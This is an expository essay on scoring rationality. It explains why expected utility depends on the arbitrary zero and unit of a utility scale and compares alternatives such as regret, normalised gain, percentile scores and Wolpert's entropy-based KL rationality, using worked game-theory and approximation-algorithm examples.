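# Scoring Rationality: Why Expected Utility Depends on the Zero Point of the Utility Scale, and What Entropy-Based Measures Do Instead

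## Utility scales, choice distributions and what a rationality score is for

A rationality score measures how well an agent's behaviour serves a goal. Its inputs are a utility function V, which gives each available action a number, higher for better, and a probability distribution p over the same actions, which gives how often the agent takes each one. Game theorists want such scores because real players fall short of perfect play, some much further than others. Artificial intelligence researchers want them to judge how far a system's behaviour amounts to pursuing a goal.

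The obvious score is expected utility, the average of V over the agent's choices. But adding a constant to V changes the score, even though the agent's preferences and choices stay the same. Whether this is a real fault depends on what utility numbers mean.

### Where utility numbers come from

At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted that utility numbers mean anything beyond an order. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, but so do 100, 0 and −8 (the figures are from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*). If the ordinalists were right, expected utility would be worthless as a guide to choice, because the best action would often depend on which numbers someone happened to choose. Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by looking at how people choose between gambles, and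 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of this approach in the 1940s.

The method assigns utility 0 to a reward a and utility 1 to a reward b that the agent prefers to a. Both numbers are arbitrary. To find the utility of a reward c that she ranks between them, we offer her a choice between c for certain and a lottery that pays b with probability x and a otherwise, and vary x until she is indifferent. If that happens at x = 1/5, then c has utility 1/5, because the lottery's expected utility is 4/5 · 0 + 1/5 · 1. If she prefers c to b, we instead offer her b for certain or a lottery between a and c. If she is indifferent when the lottery is a fair coin toss, then 1 = 1/2 · V(c), where V(c) is the utility of c, so c has utility 2. Once the first two utilities are chosen, her preferences determine all the others.

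This works only for an agent whose preferences meet several conditions. She must be able to compare any two options, and her preferences must be transitive. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer some gamble between A and C to B, and prefer B to some other gamble between A and C. Mixing two options with the same chance of the same third option must not reverse her preference between them. She must also care only about the final probabilities of a gamble's outcomes, however many stages it has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes that function as "unique up to positive affine transformation". This means that if V represents her preferences, so does aV + b, for any positive a and any b, and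 no other function does. The constant a sets the unit of the scale, and b, the offset, sets its zero.

One line shows why aV + b does as well as V. Write p·V for expected utility, the sum of p(y)V(y) over the actions y. Since probabilities add up to one,

p·(aV + b) = a(p·V) + b.

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant changes every lottery's expected utility in the same way, so the ranking of the lotteries stays the same. Other changes can alter that ranking even when they keep the rewards themselves in order. For example, squaring the utilities 0, 1 and 2 gives 0, 1 and 4. A coin toss between the worst and best rewards originally has an expected utility of 1, the same as the middle reward. After squaring, it has an expected utility of 2 and ranks above the middle reward, so the squared utilities represent different preferences.

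### Which statements survive a change of scale

Temperature behaves the same way, at least as people measured it before they knew of absolute zero. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit, so whether it is "twice as hot" depends on the scale. Equal differences remain equal on both scales. The rise from 0 to 10 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 10 to 20, and both are rises of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) called a scale an "interval scale" if its zero is set by convention and one version converts to another by an equation of the form x' = ax + b. Length and weight have a true zero, so they are measured on what he called a ratio scale, where only the unit is arbitrary and "twice as long" holds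 in both inches and centimetres.

*Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* reproduces a passage in which the measurement theorist F. S. Roberts turns this into a general test. A statement is meaningful if its truth value stays the same under every admissible change of scale. A false statement can therefore be meaningful. For example, a man's claim to weigh more than an elephant is meaningful because it is false whether the weights are in pounds or kilograms.

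Utility passes and fails the test in the same places as temperature:

- "This strategy has higher expected utility than that one" survives, because a is positive.
- "The gap between these two strategies is three times the gap between those two" survives as well. The offset drops out of each difference and the unit drops out of the ratio.
- "This strategy has expected utility 1.4" does not survive.
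- "This strategy has twice the expected utility of that one" does not survive either.

Stevens lists the mean among the statistics that an interval scale permits, but he means only that an item at the mean of a collection stays at the mean when the scale changes. The number attached to the mean does change. Expected utility is a mean, so his listing does not justify using its numerical value as a score.

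Fisher (2008) disputes this verdict on ratios in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*, defending the weatherman who calls 40 degrees Fahrenheit twice as warm as 20. Dividing the Celsius equivalents, 4.44 and −6.67, gives −0.67, but Fisher thinks both temperatures should be measured from 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which is −17.78 Celsius. The Celsius distances are then 22.22 and 11.11, and the ratio is 2 again. His arithmetic is right, but the claim now involves a third temperature, a baseline that somebody chose. If the baseline is instead the freezing point of water, 40 degrees Fahrenheit is 8 degrees above it and 20 is 12 below, which gives a ratio of −0.67. Similarly, a ratio of utilities stays the same under every change of scale if it is measured from a named baseline that is converted too, but the choice of baseline then has to be defended.

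No such fix is available for the Stefan–Boltzmann law in physics, which says that the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. The law uses the level of the temperature, and Suppes, a philosopher of science, argued that it is not empirically meaningful on a scale without an absolute zero. A rationality score that uses the level of p·V has the same problem. Physicists found an absolute zero for temperature, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't supply one for utility.

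### Two small examples and some definitions

Game theorists call a distribution over actions a mixed strategy, and a single action taken with certainty a pure strategy. Two cases show most of the ways a score can work or fail.

**Example A** has two actions with utilities V = (1, 0). The agent picks the better one with probability 0.8, so p = (0.8, 0.2) and the expected utility is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8. The example simplifies a case from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), in which a mouse heads towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The mouse's utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it misses, which is the same utility function rescaled to 2V − 1.

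**Example B** has three actions with utilities V = (0, 1, 2) and two strategies. The first, (0.3, 0, 0.7), usually takes the best action and otherwise the worst. The second, (0, 0.6, 0.4), usually takes the middle action and otherwise the best. Both have the same expected utility, since 0.7 · 2 = 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 2 = 1.4. If V is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, the agent whose preferences it represents is indifferent between the two strategies, so any score that gives them different values must measure something other than how much the agent likes the results.

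**Entropy** measures how spread out a distribution is. For a finite list of actions it is S(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), where an action with probability zero contributes nothing. In Example A, S = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.500 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A choice made with certainty has entropy 0, and a uniform choice among n actions has the largest entropy, ln n, which is 0.693 for two actions. The formula does not include utility. Wolpert's *Information Theory*, a paper on the links between game theory and statistical physics, uses a more general version that compares p with a background measure μ. It takes μ to be uniform, which for a finite list of actions amounts to counting each action once.

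**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how badly one distribution q describes another distribution p. The formula is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]. For Example A's strategy and the uniform distribution, it gives 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193. If someone watches the agent choose and compares the true 80–20 split with a fair coin, each choice adds on average 0.193 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true split. Ten independent choices therefore typically multiply those odds by about seven.

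KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Wolpert calls it a distance but warns that it is not symmetric. Swapping the arguments in Example A gives 0.223. The order matters far more in Example B, where each strategy gives one action zero probability. Using either strategy to describe a distribution that uses all three actions makes the divergence infinite, but it is finite when the roles are reversed.

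**The Boltzmann distribution** comes from physics, where it gives the probability of each state of a system when only the system's average energy is known. Applied to choices, it makes the probability of an action y proportional to exp(βV(y)). Dividing these weights by their sum, the partition function Z(β) = Σ exp(βV(y)), gives the probabilities. In Example B with β = 1, the weights are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, so Z = 11.107 and the probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, as in a very hot system, and as β grows the choice concentrates on the best action. Wolpert's formula is equivalent but has a minus sign in the exponent because he works with costs, which his players want to keep low.

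The principle of maximum entropy gives a reason to prefer this family of distributions to other models of a fallible agent. If an observer knows only a player's expected utility, many strategies fit, as Example B shows. Under the principle, he should assume the most spread-out of them, since any other would build in information that he does not have. That strategy is always a Boltzmann distribution. Wolpert points out that a player who maximises expected utility at a fixed entropy also follows a Boltzmann distribution. MacDermott and colleagues use the family to cover every level of competence, so that an agent need not be perfect to count as pursuing a goal. Wolpert's own score, KL rationality, is the β of the Boltzmann distribution closest to p.

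### What the score has to do

A rationality score R(V, p) needs a source for the utilities V. Von Neumann's method cannot supply them here, because it infers the agent's utilities from her choices on the assumption that she maximises expected utility. Whenever the method works, the choices being scored will therefore look perfectly rational. In Wolpert's setting, V comes with the rules of the game. MacDermott and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about what a system might be optimising, to be tested against behaviour. In both cases the zero of V is a convention, and for this reason MacDermott and colleagues require a measure of goal-directedness to stay the same when V is translated or rescaled. The essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes the same invariance and adds that the measure should ideally not be too sensitive to oddities such as the utility of the worst outcome.

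The simplest use of R is to rank strategies under one fixed V, for example to check whether a player did better this week than last at the same game with the same payoffs. Expected utility works for this, because changing the offset moves both weeks' scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone who only needs such rankings can ignore the zero point.

A more ambitious use of a rationality score is to compare p under V with p' under a different V'. This could show whether one agent is better at its task than another agent is at a different task, or whether a system's behaviour fits one goal better than a rival goal. Expected utility is a problem here because V and V' each have their own offset, and nothing in either agent's preferences determines where one zero lies relative to the other. Example B's strategies score 1.4 against 0.8 in Example A, but subtracting 2 from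 every utility in Example B lowers their score to −0.6.

Wolpert's work shows how much we would give up by refusing to make such comparisons, because in a game V changes even when the player's tastes do not. Her utility for each move is its average payoff against the other players' strategies, so it changes when they change those strategies. Suppose she wins 1 for matching her opponent's coin and 0 otherwise. If the opponent shows heads 90 per cent of the time, heads and tails are worth 0.9 and 0.1 to her. If the opponent drops to 60 per cent, they are worth 0.6 and 0.4. A player who picks heads with probability 0.8 has expected utility 0.74 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, though her own behaviour has not changed. The second pair of utilities is 0.25 times the first plus 0.375, so the opponent has in effect changed the unit and offset of her scale. Wolpert therefore rejects expected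 payoff as a description of how capable a player is. He wants to know how sharply her choices concentrate on her best moves, whatever those moves are worth.

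## How adding a constant changes the expected-utility score

One player has the utilities V = (1, 0) of Example A and picks the better action with probability 0.8, so her expected-utility score is 0.8. A second player has utilities V' = (10, 9) and chooses by tossing a fair coin, so his score is 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 9 = 9.5. Taken at face value, these scores imply that the second player is almost twelve times as rational as the first, even though he chooses at random and she usually picks the better action.

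Subtracting 10 from both of his utilities gives (0, −1), which represent the same preferences. He still tosses the same coin, but his score is now −0.5. Subtracting 9 instead gives (1, 0), the same utilities as hers, and his score is 0.5. V and V' differ only by a constant, so they represent the same preference for the first action over the second, which she usually acts on and he ignores.

Adding a constant c to the utilities changes the score by c, whatever the strategy, because p·(V + c) = p·V + c. Since c can be any number, his score can be too. If we add c only to his utilities, he scores higher than her when c is above −8.7 and lower when it is below.

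The example works without the coin. A player with utilities (10, 9) who always picks the worse action scores 9, while a player with utilities (1, 0) who always picks the better one scores 1. Anyone can therefore tell from the utility functions alone which player will score higher.

Changing the unit of utility also changes the score, since p·(aV) = a(p·V). Suppose we fix the offset by giving each player's worst action utility 0. A third player has utilities (100, 0) and picks the better action only 1 per cent of the time. Her score is 1, which is higher than the 0.8 of the player who picks the better action 80 per cent of the time, but only because her utilities use a smaller unit.

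The choice of zero also determines whether a change of unit, such as doubling every utility, raises or lowers the score. Doubling the utilities (1, 0) raises a coin-tosser's score from 0.5 to 1, but doubling (0, −1) lowers it from −0.5 to −1. If the utilities are (0.5, −0.5), his score is 0 and doubling them leaves it unchanged.

### Why no formula applied to p·V can fix it

No transformation of expected utility can remove its dependence on the zero point and still distinguish between agents. This rules out squashing it into the range from 0 to 1, or calling an agent rational once p·V passes some threshold. Suppose a score has the form R(V, p) = f(p·V) for some function f, and stays the same whenever we add a constant to V. Take any two numbers s and t, and any V and p for which p·V = s. Adding the constant t − s to V makes the expected utility t, so the score is now f(t). Since adding a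 constant doesn't change the score, f(t) = f(s). This holds for any s and t, so f must give every agent the same score.

Subtracting 8.7 from the coin-tosser's utilities lowers his expected utility from 9.5 to 0.8. Any f that ignores offsets must therefore give 9.5 and 0.8 the same value, so it cannot distinguish the first two players.

Making the score depend on p as well as on expected utility does not help. If R(V, p) = f(p·V, p), we can hold p fixed and repeat the argument to show that f(s, p) = f(t, p) for all s and t, so the score depends on p alone. It would give the strategy (0.8, 0.2) the same value under the utilities (1, 0), where the player is usually right, and under (0, 1), where she is usually wrong. This rules out every combination of expected utility and entropy, because entropy is a function of p.

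So fixing the score requires some further fact about V. One option is to subtract a baseline m, such as the utility of the best action or the average utility of all the actions. Adding c to V raises both p·V and m by c, so the difference d = p·V − m stays the same.

A single baseline can remove the dependence on the offset, but not the dependence on the unit as well. If a score uses only p·V and m and is unaffected by the offset, it can depend only on d. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number a multiplies d by a, so a score that is also unaffected by the unit must give every positive d the same value, and likewise every negative d. Such a score can show only whether the agent is above, level with or below the baseline. To make this score graded, we need a second quantity to set the unit. Regret is just the difference between the best utility and p·V, so it still depends on the unit,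 while normalised gain divides one difference by another, which cancels the unit.

### Wolpert's objection

In *A Predictive Theory of Games*, Wolpert (2018) looks for a way to judge how rational a player is from her behaviour alone, without a model of how she reaches her decisions. He thinks it reasonable to call two strategies equally rational if they have the same expected utility, p·V, within one "environment", his word for the utilities that the other players' strategies give her moves. He rejects p·V for comparisons between environments because it depends on the range of V's values as well as on how peaked p is around the better actions. He also notes, in parentheses, that just adding a constant to V changes the score.

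A player who does at least as well as she would by choosing at random has an expected utility between the average of V over the actions and its maximum. This range is 0.5 to 1 for V = (1, 0) and 9.5 to 10 for V' = (10, 9). The coin-tosser's 9.5 is the lowest score such a player can get under V', while 0.8 is more than halfway up the range under V. Wolpert prefers to describe a player by an inverse temperature β, partly because β runs from 0 to infinity in every game and for every player, whatever the others do. He describes β as the expected-utility level normalised for the changing range, which is the idea behind KL rationality.

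The complaint about translation seems decisive to me wherever the zero of utility is a convention.

The complaint about range is weaker. If both environments use the same utility scale, a wider range means more is at stake. A player who picks the better action 80 per cent of the time gains more when that action is worth 100 extra units than when it is worth one. Someone who cares about consequences may want a score to reflect this difference, but Wolpert does not, because he is asking how well the player discriminates between her moves.

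### When other players set the offset

In a game, an offset can appear without anyone changing the utility scale. Suppose the row player chooses Top or Bottom, her opponent chooses Left or Right, and her payoffs are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 11 |
| Bottom | 0 | 10 |

Top scores 1 more than Bottom whatever the opponent does. A player who chooses Top 80 per cent of the time scores 0.8 against Left and 10.8 against Right, or 0.8 + 10r on average if the opponent plays Right with probability r. Her score therefore depends more on the opponent's choices, which can change it by up to 10, than on her own, which can change it by at most 1.

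All four payoffs are on the same scale, and she prefers facing Right to facing Left ten times as strongly as she prefers Top to Bottom. The score of 10.8 therefore accurately measures how well things go for her, but it is a poor measure of how well she plays, because the extra 10 comes from her opponent's choice. This problem would remain even if utility had an absolute zero, as temperature does.

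Game theorists call the part of a payoff that a player cannot influence "nonstrategic". *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) splits any finite game into nonstrategic, "potential" and "harmonic" components that add up to the original. The potential component captures interactions equivalent to a game in which the players share a common interest, and the harmonic component captures the conflicts between their interests. In the nonstrategic component, as *Decomposition of games* (2019) defines it, each player's payoff depends only on what the other players do.

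The nonstrategic part of the row player's payoffs in the table is the average of each column, 0.5 against Left and 10.5 against Right. Subtracting it leaves 0.5 for Top and −0.5 for Bottom in both columns. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) calls a game "normalized" when each player's payoffs sum to zero over her own choices for any fixed choice by the others, as the row player's now do. Playing Top 80 per cent of the time scores 0.8 · 0.5 − 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.3 against either column. The opponent's choice no longer shifts the score, but only because we now measure the row player's payoff relative to what she would get by choosing at random.

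The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the nonstrategic part can matter. Suppose each of two players gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. Two cooperators still score higher than two defectors, although each cooperator is choosing the action that is individually worse.

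We remove the nonstrategic part by subtracting 3.5 from a player's payoffs when the other player cooperates and 0.5 when the other defects. Defecting is then always worth 0.5 and cooperating −0.5. Each player still gains 1 by defecting instead of cooperating, but mutual defection is now the best result for both, so there is no dilemma. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* shows more generally that the nonstrategic component has no effect on a game's equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. It does strongly affect how good those equilibria are for the players. Expected utility combines the strategic and nonstrategic components in one score.

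A positive affine change to the payoffs leaves every player's best responses unchanged. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) proves a converse for transformations that act player by player and strategy by strategy: if such a transformation preserves best responses in every game, it must be positive affine. If a score is meant to measure how players respond to their situation, there is good reason for it not to depend on the offset or unit of the payoffs. There is no similar reason for it to stay the same when the payoffs are squared, since squaring changes some player's best responses in at least one game.

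Wolpert makes a related point about prediction in his *Information Theory* paper, which uses costs instead of payoffs. He argues that an observer predicting a game before it starts is more likely to know something about how close the players are to being rational than about their expected costs. He also argues that the observer cannot use a player's expected cost if he wants his knowledge of her to be relatively independent of what the others do. In the table above, suppose the observer knows only that the row player averaged 0.8 against Left. He cannot expect the same average against Right, where every strategy averages at least 10. If he knows that she tends to pick the better row 80 per cent of the time, he at least has a prediction that makes sense against both.

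Removing the offset still does not isolate a fixed personal trait. Wolpert concedes that players' KL rationalities reflect the structure of the game as much as the players' characteristics. One reason is that opponents can make a game harder to learn. If the payoff of each move varies widely from round to round, a player with limited experience will have more trouble working out which move is best on average, so she may spread her choices more widely.

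### Where the expected-utility score works

Expected utility is adequate for ranking strategies under one fixed utility function V. Wolpert shows that his alternative, KL rationality, gives the same ranking in this case. Two strategies have the same KL rationality exactly when they have the same expected utility, and a higher expected utility means a higher KL rationality.

The score also works for comparing two players who face the same situations, since the offsets cancel when we subtract one player's average from the other's. Suppose two people play the table game for 100 rounds each and both choose Top 80 per cent of the time in every situation, but one meets Right in 50 rounds and averages 5.8, while the other meets it in 60 rounds and averages 6.8. That gap of 1 is as large as the gap between perfect play and the worst possible play, and it comes entirely from how often each player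 met Right. Duplicate bridge reduces this problem by having different tables play the same deals, so a pair's luck with the cards largely cancels when the organisers compare results.

Totals need more care than averages when the number of rounds can vary, because adding a constant to every round adds more to a long game than to a short one. With utilities of (10, 9) in each round, an extra round adds at least 9 to a player's total, however badly she plays it. With (0, −1), an extra round can never raise her total. If she can decide when to stop, she has a reason to keep playing in the first case and to quit in the second. The constant has therefore changed her preferences between long and short games, not just the zero point. Affine invariance applies to the utilities of complete outcomes, and a score should change when the preferences over those outcomes change.

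The level of expected utility is meaningful when people agree on a zero and a unit. If success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, p·V is the probability of success. The mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.8, and a mouse that scores 0.4 is half as likely to succeed. These interpretations hold only under that convention. If success counts as +1 and failure as −1, the same two mice score 0.6 and −0.2.

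Money works in a similar way. An expected profit of 1,400 euros is twice an expected profit of 700 euros, and it stays twice as large after conversion to dollars. This ratio treats breaking even as zero. Counting total wealth instead would give a different ratio, so people comparing strategies have to agree on which to use. Expected profit measures how well a strategy makes money, which may differ from how well it serves the person using it. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a certain 600 euros to a gamble with an expected profit of 700.

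Even on an agreed scale, the level of expected utility does not measure skill. Suppose two chess players each choose between two moves. In the first player's position, the better move wins with probability 0.95 and the worse one with probability 0.90. In the second player's position, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05. If the first player chooses by tossing a coin, she wins with probability 0.925, and if the second player finds the better move, he wins with probability 0.10. Someone betting on the games wants those two numbers, but a coach picking a team wants to know who found the better move, so he has to allow for the 0.90 and 0.05 that the players would have had even with the worse move.

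## Repairs without entropy: regret, normalised gain and percentile scores

The coach can make this allowance by subtracting the worse move's winning chance from each player's winning chance, then dividing by the gap between the two moves' chances. The player who tossed a coin gets (0.925 − 0.90)/0.05 = 0.5, and the player who found the better move gets (0.10 − 0.05)/0.05 = 1. Both results stay the same if we add a constant to the utilities or change their unit, so a score can be fully affine-invariant without using entropy.

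### Ratios and regret

A simpler idea is to divide the player's expected utility by the utility of the best action. In Example A this gives 0.8/1 = 0.8. Adding 9 to both utilities raises the ratio to 9.8/10 = 0.98. Subtracting 1 from the original utilities makes the best action worth 0, so the ratio is undefined. Subtracting 2 instead makes the best action worth −1 and the player's expected utility −1.2, so her ratio is 1.2. Someone who always picks the worse action would then have a ratio of 2, so worse play earns a higher score.

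The ratio needs a meaningful zero, such as a zero chance of winning. Even then it can mislead, because the chess player who tossed a coin still scores 97 per cent (0.925/0.95, the player's winning chance divided by the best available).

Regret is the utility of the best action minus the player's expected utility, max V − p·V. In Example A it is 0.2, whatever constant we add to the utilities. It equals the utility lost by each mistake multiplied by the mistake's probability. In Example B, the first strategy loses 2 with probability 0.3 and the second loses 1 with probability 0.6, so both have a regret of 0.6. Regret also solves the problem of the opponent who plays Left or Right, because a player who chooses Top 80 per cent of the time has a regret of 0.2 against either column.

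Multiplying Example A's utilities by 10 raises the regret from 0.2 to 2. This is right if the stakes are ten times higher, but if only the unit of the utility scale has changed, the player is no worse than before. Two agents' preferences don't give us a common unit for their utilities, so we can't use regret to tell which of them is better at pursuing her own goal.

### Normalised gain

Normalised gain removes both the offset and the unit. It divides the player's gain over a baseline m by the largest gain available:

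G = (p·V − m)/(max V − m).

If the baseline is uniform choice, m is the average utility of the actions. In Example A that is 0.5, so G = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the baseline is the worst action, m = 0 and G = 0.8. Replacing V with aV + b multiplies both differences by a, which cancels. G therefore stays the same, but only if m changes along with V, as the expected utility of any fixed strategy does. The table shows Example A's scores under three changes of scale.

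| Score | V = (1, 0) | V = (10, 9) | V = (0, −1) | V = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to best | 0.8 | 0.98 | undefined | 0.8 |
| Regret | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Normalised gain, uniform baseline | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Normalised gain, worst-action baseline | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Rearranging the formula gives p·V = G · max V + (1 − G) · m. A gain of 0.6 over uniform choice therefore means the player has the same expected utility as someone who takes the best action with probability 0.6 and otherwise chooses uniformly at random.

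In the coin-matching game, the player's expected utility fell from 0.74 to 0.56 when her opponent changed strategy, but her normalised gain over uniform choice stayed at 0.6 (0.24/0.4 before the change and 0.06/0.1 after). Like Wolpert's β, normalised gain has the same range in every game. It runs from 0 to 1 for anyone who does at least as well as chance.

When there are only two actions and their utilities differ, we can rescale the better action's utility to 1 and the worse one's to 0. An affine-invariant score can then depend only on how often the player picks the better action. Any two such scores that increase with this frequency rank all players in the same order, so rankings can differ only when there are at least three actions.

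In Example B, both strategies have a gain of 0.4 over uniform choice and 0.7 over the worst action. If the worst action were worth −8 instead of 0, the second strategy, (0, 0.6, 0.4), would still have an expected utility of 1.4, because it never takes that action. But its gain over the worst action would rise to 9.4/10 = 0.94, and its gain over uniform choice would rise to 0.84. Avoiding the worst action deserves some credit if a careless player might take it, but the higher score is misleading if nobody would consider it.

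The uniform baseline is less sensitive to a single terrible action, but it makes negative scores hard to compare. Always taking the worst action scores −1 in Example A, −3 when three actions are worth 1 and a fourth is worth 0, and −1/3 when three are worth 0 and a fourth is worth 1. With either baseline, the formula is undefined when all the actions have the same utility, because the best action is then no better than the baseline.

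### How computer scientists came to the same formula

For many optimisation problems, no known fast algorithm always finds the best solution. Computer scientists therefore look for algorithms that guarantee a solution close to the best, and they usually measure closeness by the ratio of the two solutions' values. Demange and Paschos (1999), in *Asymptotic differential approximation ratio*, object that this ratio changes under affine transformations. Their main example uses two network problems. One is to find the smallest vertex cover, which is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link. The other is to find the largest independent set, which is a set of points with no links between them. The points outside a vertex cover always form an independent set, so solving one problem solves the other.

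In a network of 100 points joined into 50 separate pairs, the smallest cover has 50 points, one from each pair, and the largest independent set also has 50. If an algorithm returns a cover of 90 points, the remaining 10 form an independent set. The cover is 1.8 times the best size, while the independent set is a fifth of the best size. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, a survey, reports that for any network a fast algorithm can find a cover at most twice the smallest size, but that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the largest independent set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

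The guarantee for covers can also be uninformative, as Ausiello and Paschos (2005) point out in *Differential approximation*. The standard algorithm picks links that share no points until it can add no more, then takes both ends of each. In the network of 50 pairs, it returns all 100 points, which is the worst possible cover but still only twice the size of the best.

Demange and Paschos replace the usual ratio with the "differential approximation ratio", which is normalised gain with the worst solution as its baseline. The worst cover contains all 100 points, so the cover's ratio is (100 − 90)/(100 − 50) = 0.2. The worst independent set contains none, so the independent set's ratio is (10 − 0)/(50 − 0) = 0.2. Demange and Paschos describe an algorithm with a ratio of 1 − ε as behaving to an extent ε like the most stupid algorithm and otherwise like the most intelligent one.

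Ausiello and Paschos also report a proof that no ratio based only on the achieved and best values can be independent of both the offset and the unit of the scale. This agrees with the earlier argument that a single baseline cannot give a graded score with that property.

Using the worst solution as a baseline has drawbacks. It can be as hard to find as the best one, as with the longest route for a travelling salesman. It can also be so bad that mediocre solutions score well. In graph colouring, the aim is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that linked points always differ, and the worst solution gives every point its own colour. Ausiello and Paschos cite an algorithm with a guaranteed differential ratio of 289/360, about 0.80, although under the usual ratio the problem is among the hardest to approximate. On a network of 1,000 points that needs only 10 colours,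 a solution with 205 colours would meet that guarantee.

Both conventions remain in use. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013), a paper on dropping data when a system cannot process it all, defines one error relative to the maximum value and another relative to the range from minimum to maximum. Example A has an error of 0.2 by both definitions. Adding 9 to the utilities reduces the first error to 0.02 and leaves the second at 0.2.

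Researchers who train AI systems to play video games often use a different baseline. They subtract a random player's score from the system's score, then divide by the difference between a human's score and the random player's. If random play earns 200 points, a human 1,200 and the system 1,000, the normalised score is 0.8. This makes games with different point systems comparable. A system that outplays the human can score well above 1, and in a game where the human barely beats random play, a small improvement in points can produce a very large normalised score.

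### Percentile scores

Another way to judge a player is to take all the mixed strategies she could have used, weight them uniformly, and find the share with lower expected utility than hers. Wolpert suggests this in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, as an alternative to his own assumption about what stays constant in a player's behaviour. He notes that work on "collective intelligence", which deals with designing groups of agents, calls essentially the same quantity "intelligence".

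In Example A, a mixed strategy is the probability of picking the better action. If we draw that probability uniformly between 0 and 1, it exceeds the player's 0.8 in 20 per cent of cases, so the player does better than the other 80 per cent.

In Example B, the mixed strategies form a triangle with one action at each corner. Those with an expected utility above 1.4 fill a smaller triangle at the best action's corner. Its other two corners are the example's two strategies: (0.3, 0, 0.7), which lies 30 per cent of the way along the side towards the worst action, and (0, 0.6, 0.4), which lies 60 per cent of the way along the side towards the middle action. The smaller triangle therefore covers 0.3 · 0.6 = 18 per cent of the area, which is the share of mixed strategies that do better than these two.

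Affine changes don't affect these shares, because they never change which of two strategies has the higher expected utility. Example A has the higher normalised gain with either baseline (0.6 against 0.4, or 0.8 against 0.7), but Example B has the higher percentile because it beats a larger share of the alternatives. With two actions, a randomly drawn strategy is equally likely to have any expected utility between the worst and the best. With the three actions of Example B, most random strategies fall in the middle of that range, because getting close to the best result requires putting most of the probability on one action.

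In the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures what an intelligent agent achieves with a logarithmic percentile. He counts the possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. The score, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that share. Each extra bit halves the share, so an outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits. He chose a logarithm because the shares quickly become tiny. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random rearrangements of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

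Yudkowsky adds that if we know the agent's utility function and the likely consequences of each plan, we can measure how improbable it is that a plan drawn from all possible plans would have an expected utility at least as high as the agent's plan. If we treat mixed strategies as the plans, this is Wolpert's percentile on a logarithmic scale. Example A scores log₂(1/0.20) = 2.32 bits and Example B scores log₂(1/0.18) = 2.47 bits. Perfect play scores infinitely many bits, because the strategies that match it make up a zero share of all strategies.

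### Do percentiles need only an ordering?

Part of the appeal of a percentile is that, for a single action, it depends only on how the actions rank and not on the numerical values of their utilities. The middle action in Example B is better than one action and worse than another whether the utilities are (0, 1, 2) or (0, 1, 8). Any increasing transformation of the utilities leaves its percentile unchanged.

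This is false for mixed strategies. Cubing the utilities of Example B gives (0, 1, 8), which keeps the three actions in order. The two strategies were tied before, but the first now has an expected utility of 0.7 · 8 = 5.6 and the second has 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 8 = 3.8. The share of alternatives that beat the first strategy falls from 18 to 10 per cent, while the share that beat the second rises from 18 to 32 per cent. The problem does not appear in two-action cases like Example A, because any increasing transformation of two utilities is also a positive affine one.

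Wolpert correctly says that his percentile needs only an ordering of mixed strategies. But this ordering contains much more information than a ranking of actions, because it fixes the utilities up to offset and unit, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Wolpert proposes that a player is "just as smart" after a non-affine change in her utilities if she adapts her strategy so that the same share of alternatives beats her. In Example B with cubed utilities, keeping that share at 18 per cent requires an expected utility of about 4.83. A player who mixes only the best and worst actions would reach this by taking the best one 60 per cent of the time, down from 70 per cent.

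If we score each action separately and then average, the score depends on the utilities only through how they rank the actions. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does this with Yudkowsky's bits. In Example B, the best action is worth log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, the middle one log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 and the worst 0. The first strategy averages 1.11 bits and the second 0.98, and cubing the utilities changes neither number. But if the agent's utilities are (0, 1, 2), she is indifferent between these strategies, even though their scores differ. Averaging bits amounts to replacing her utilities with (0, 0.585, 1.585) and computing expected utility.

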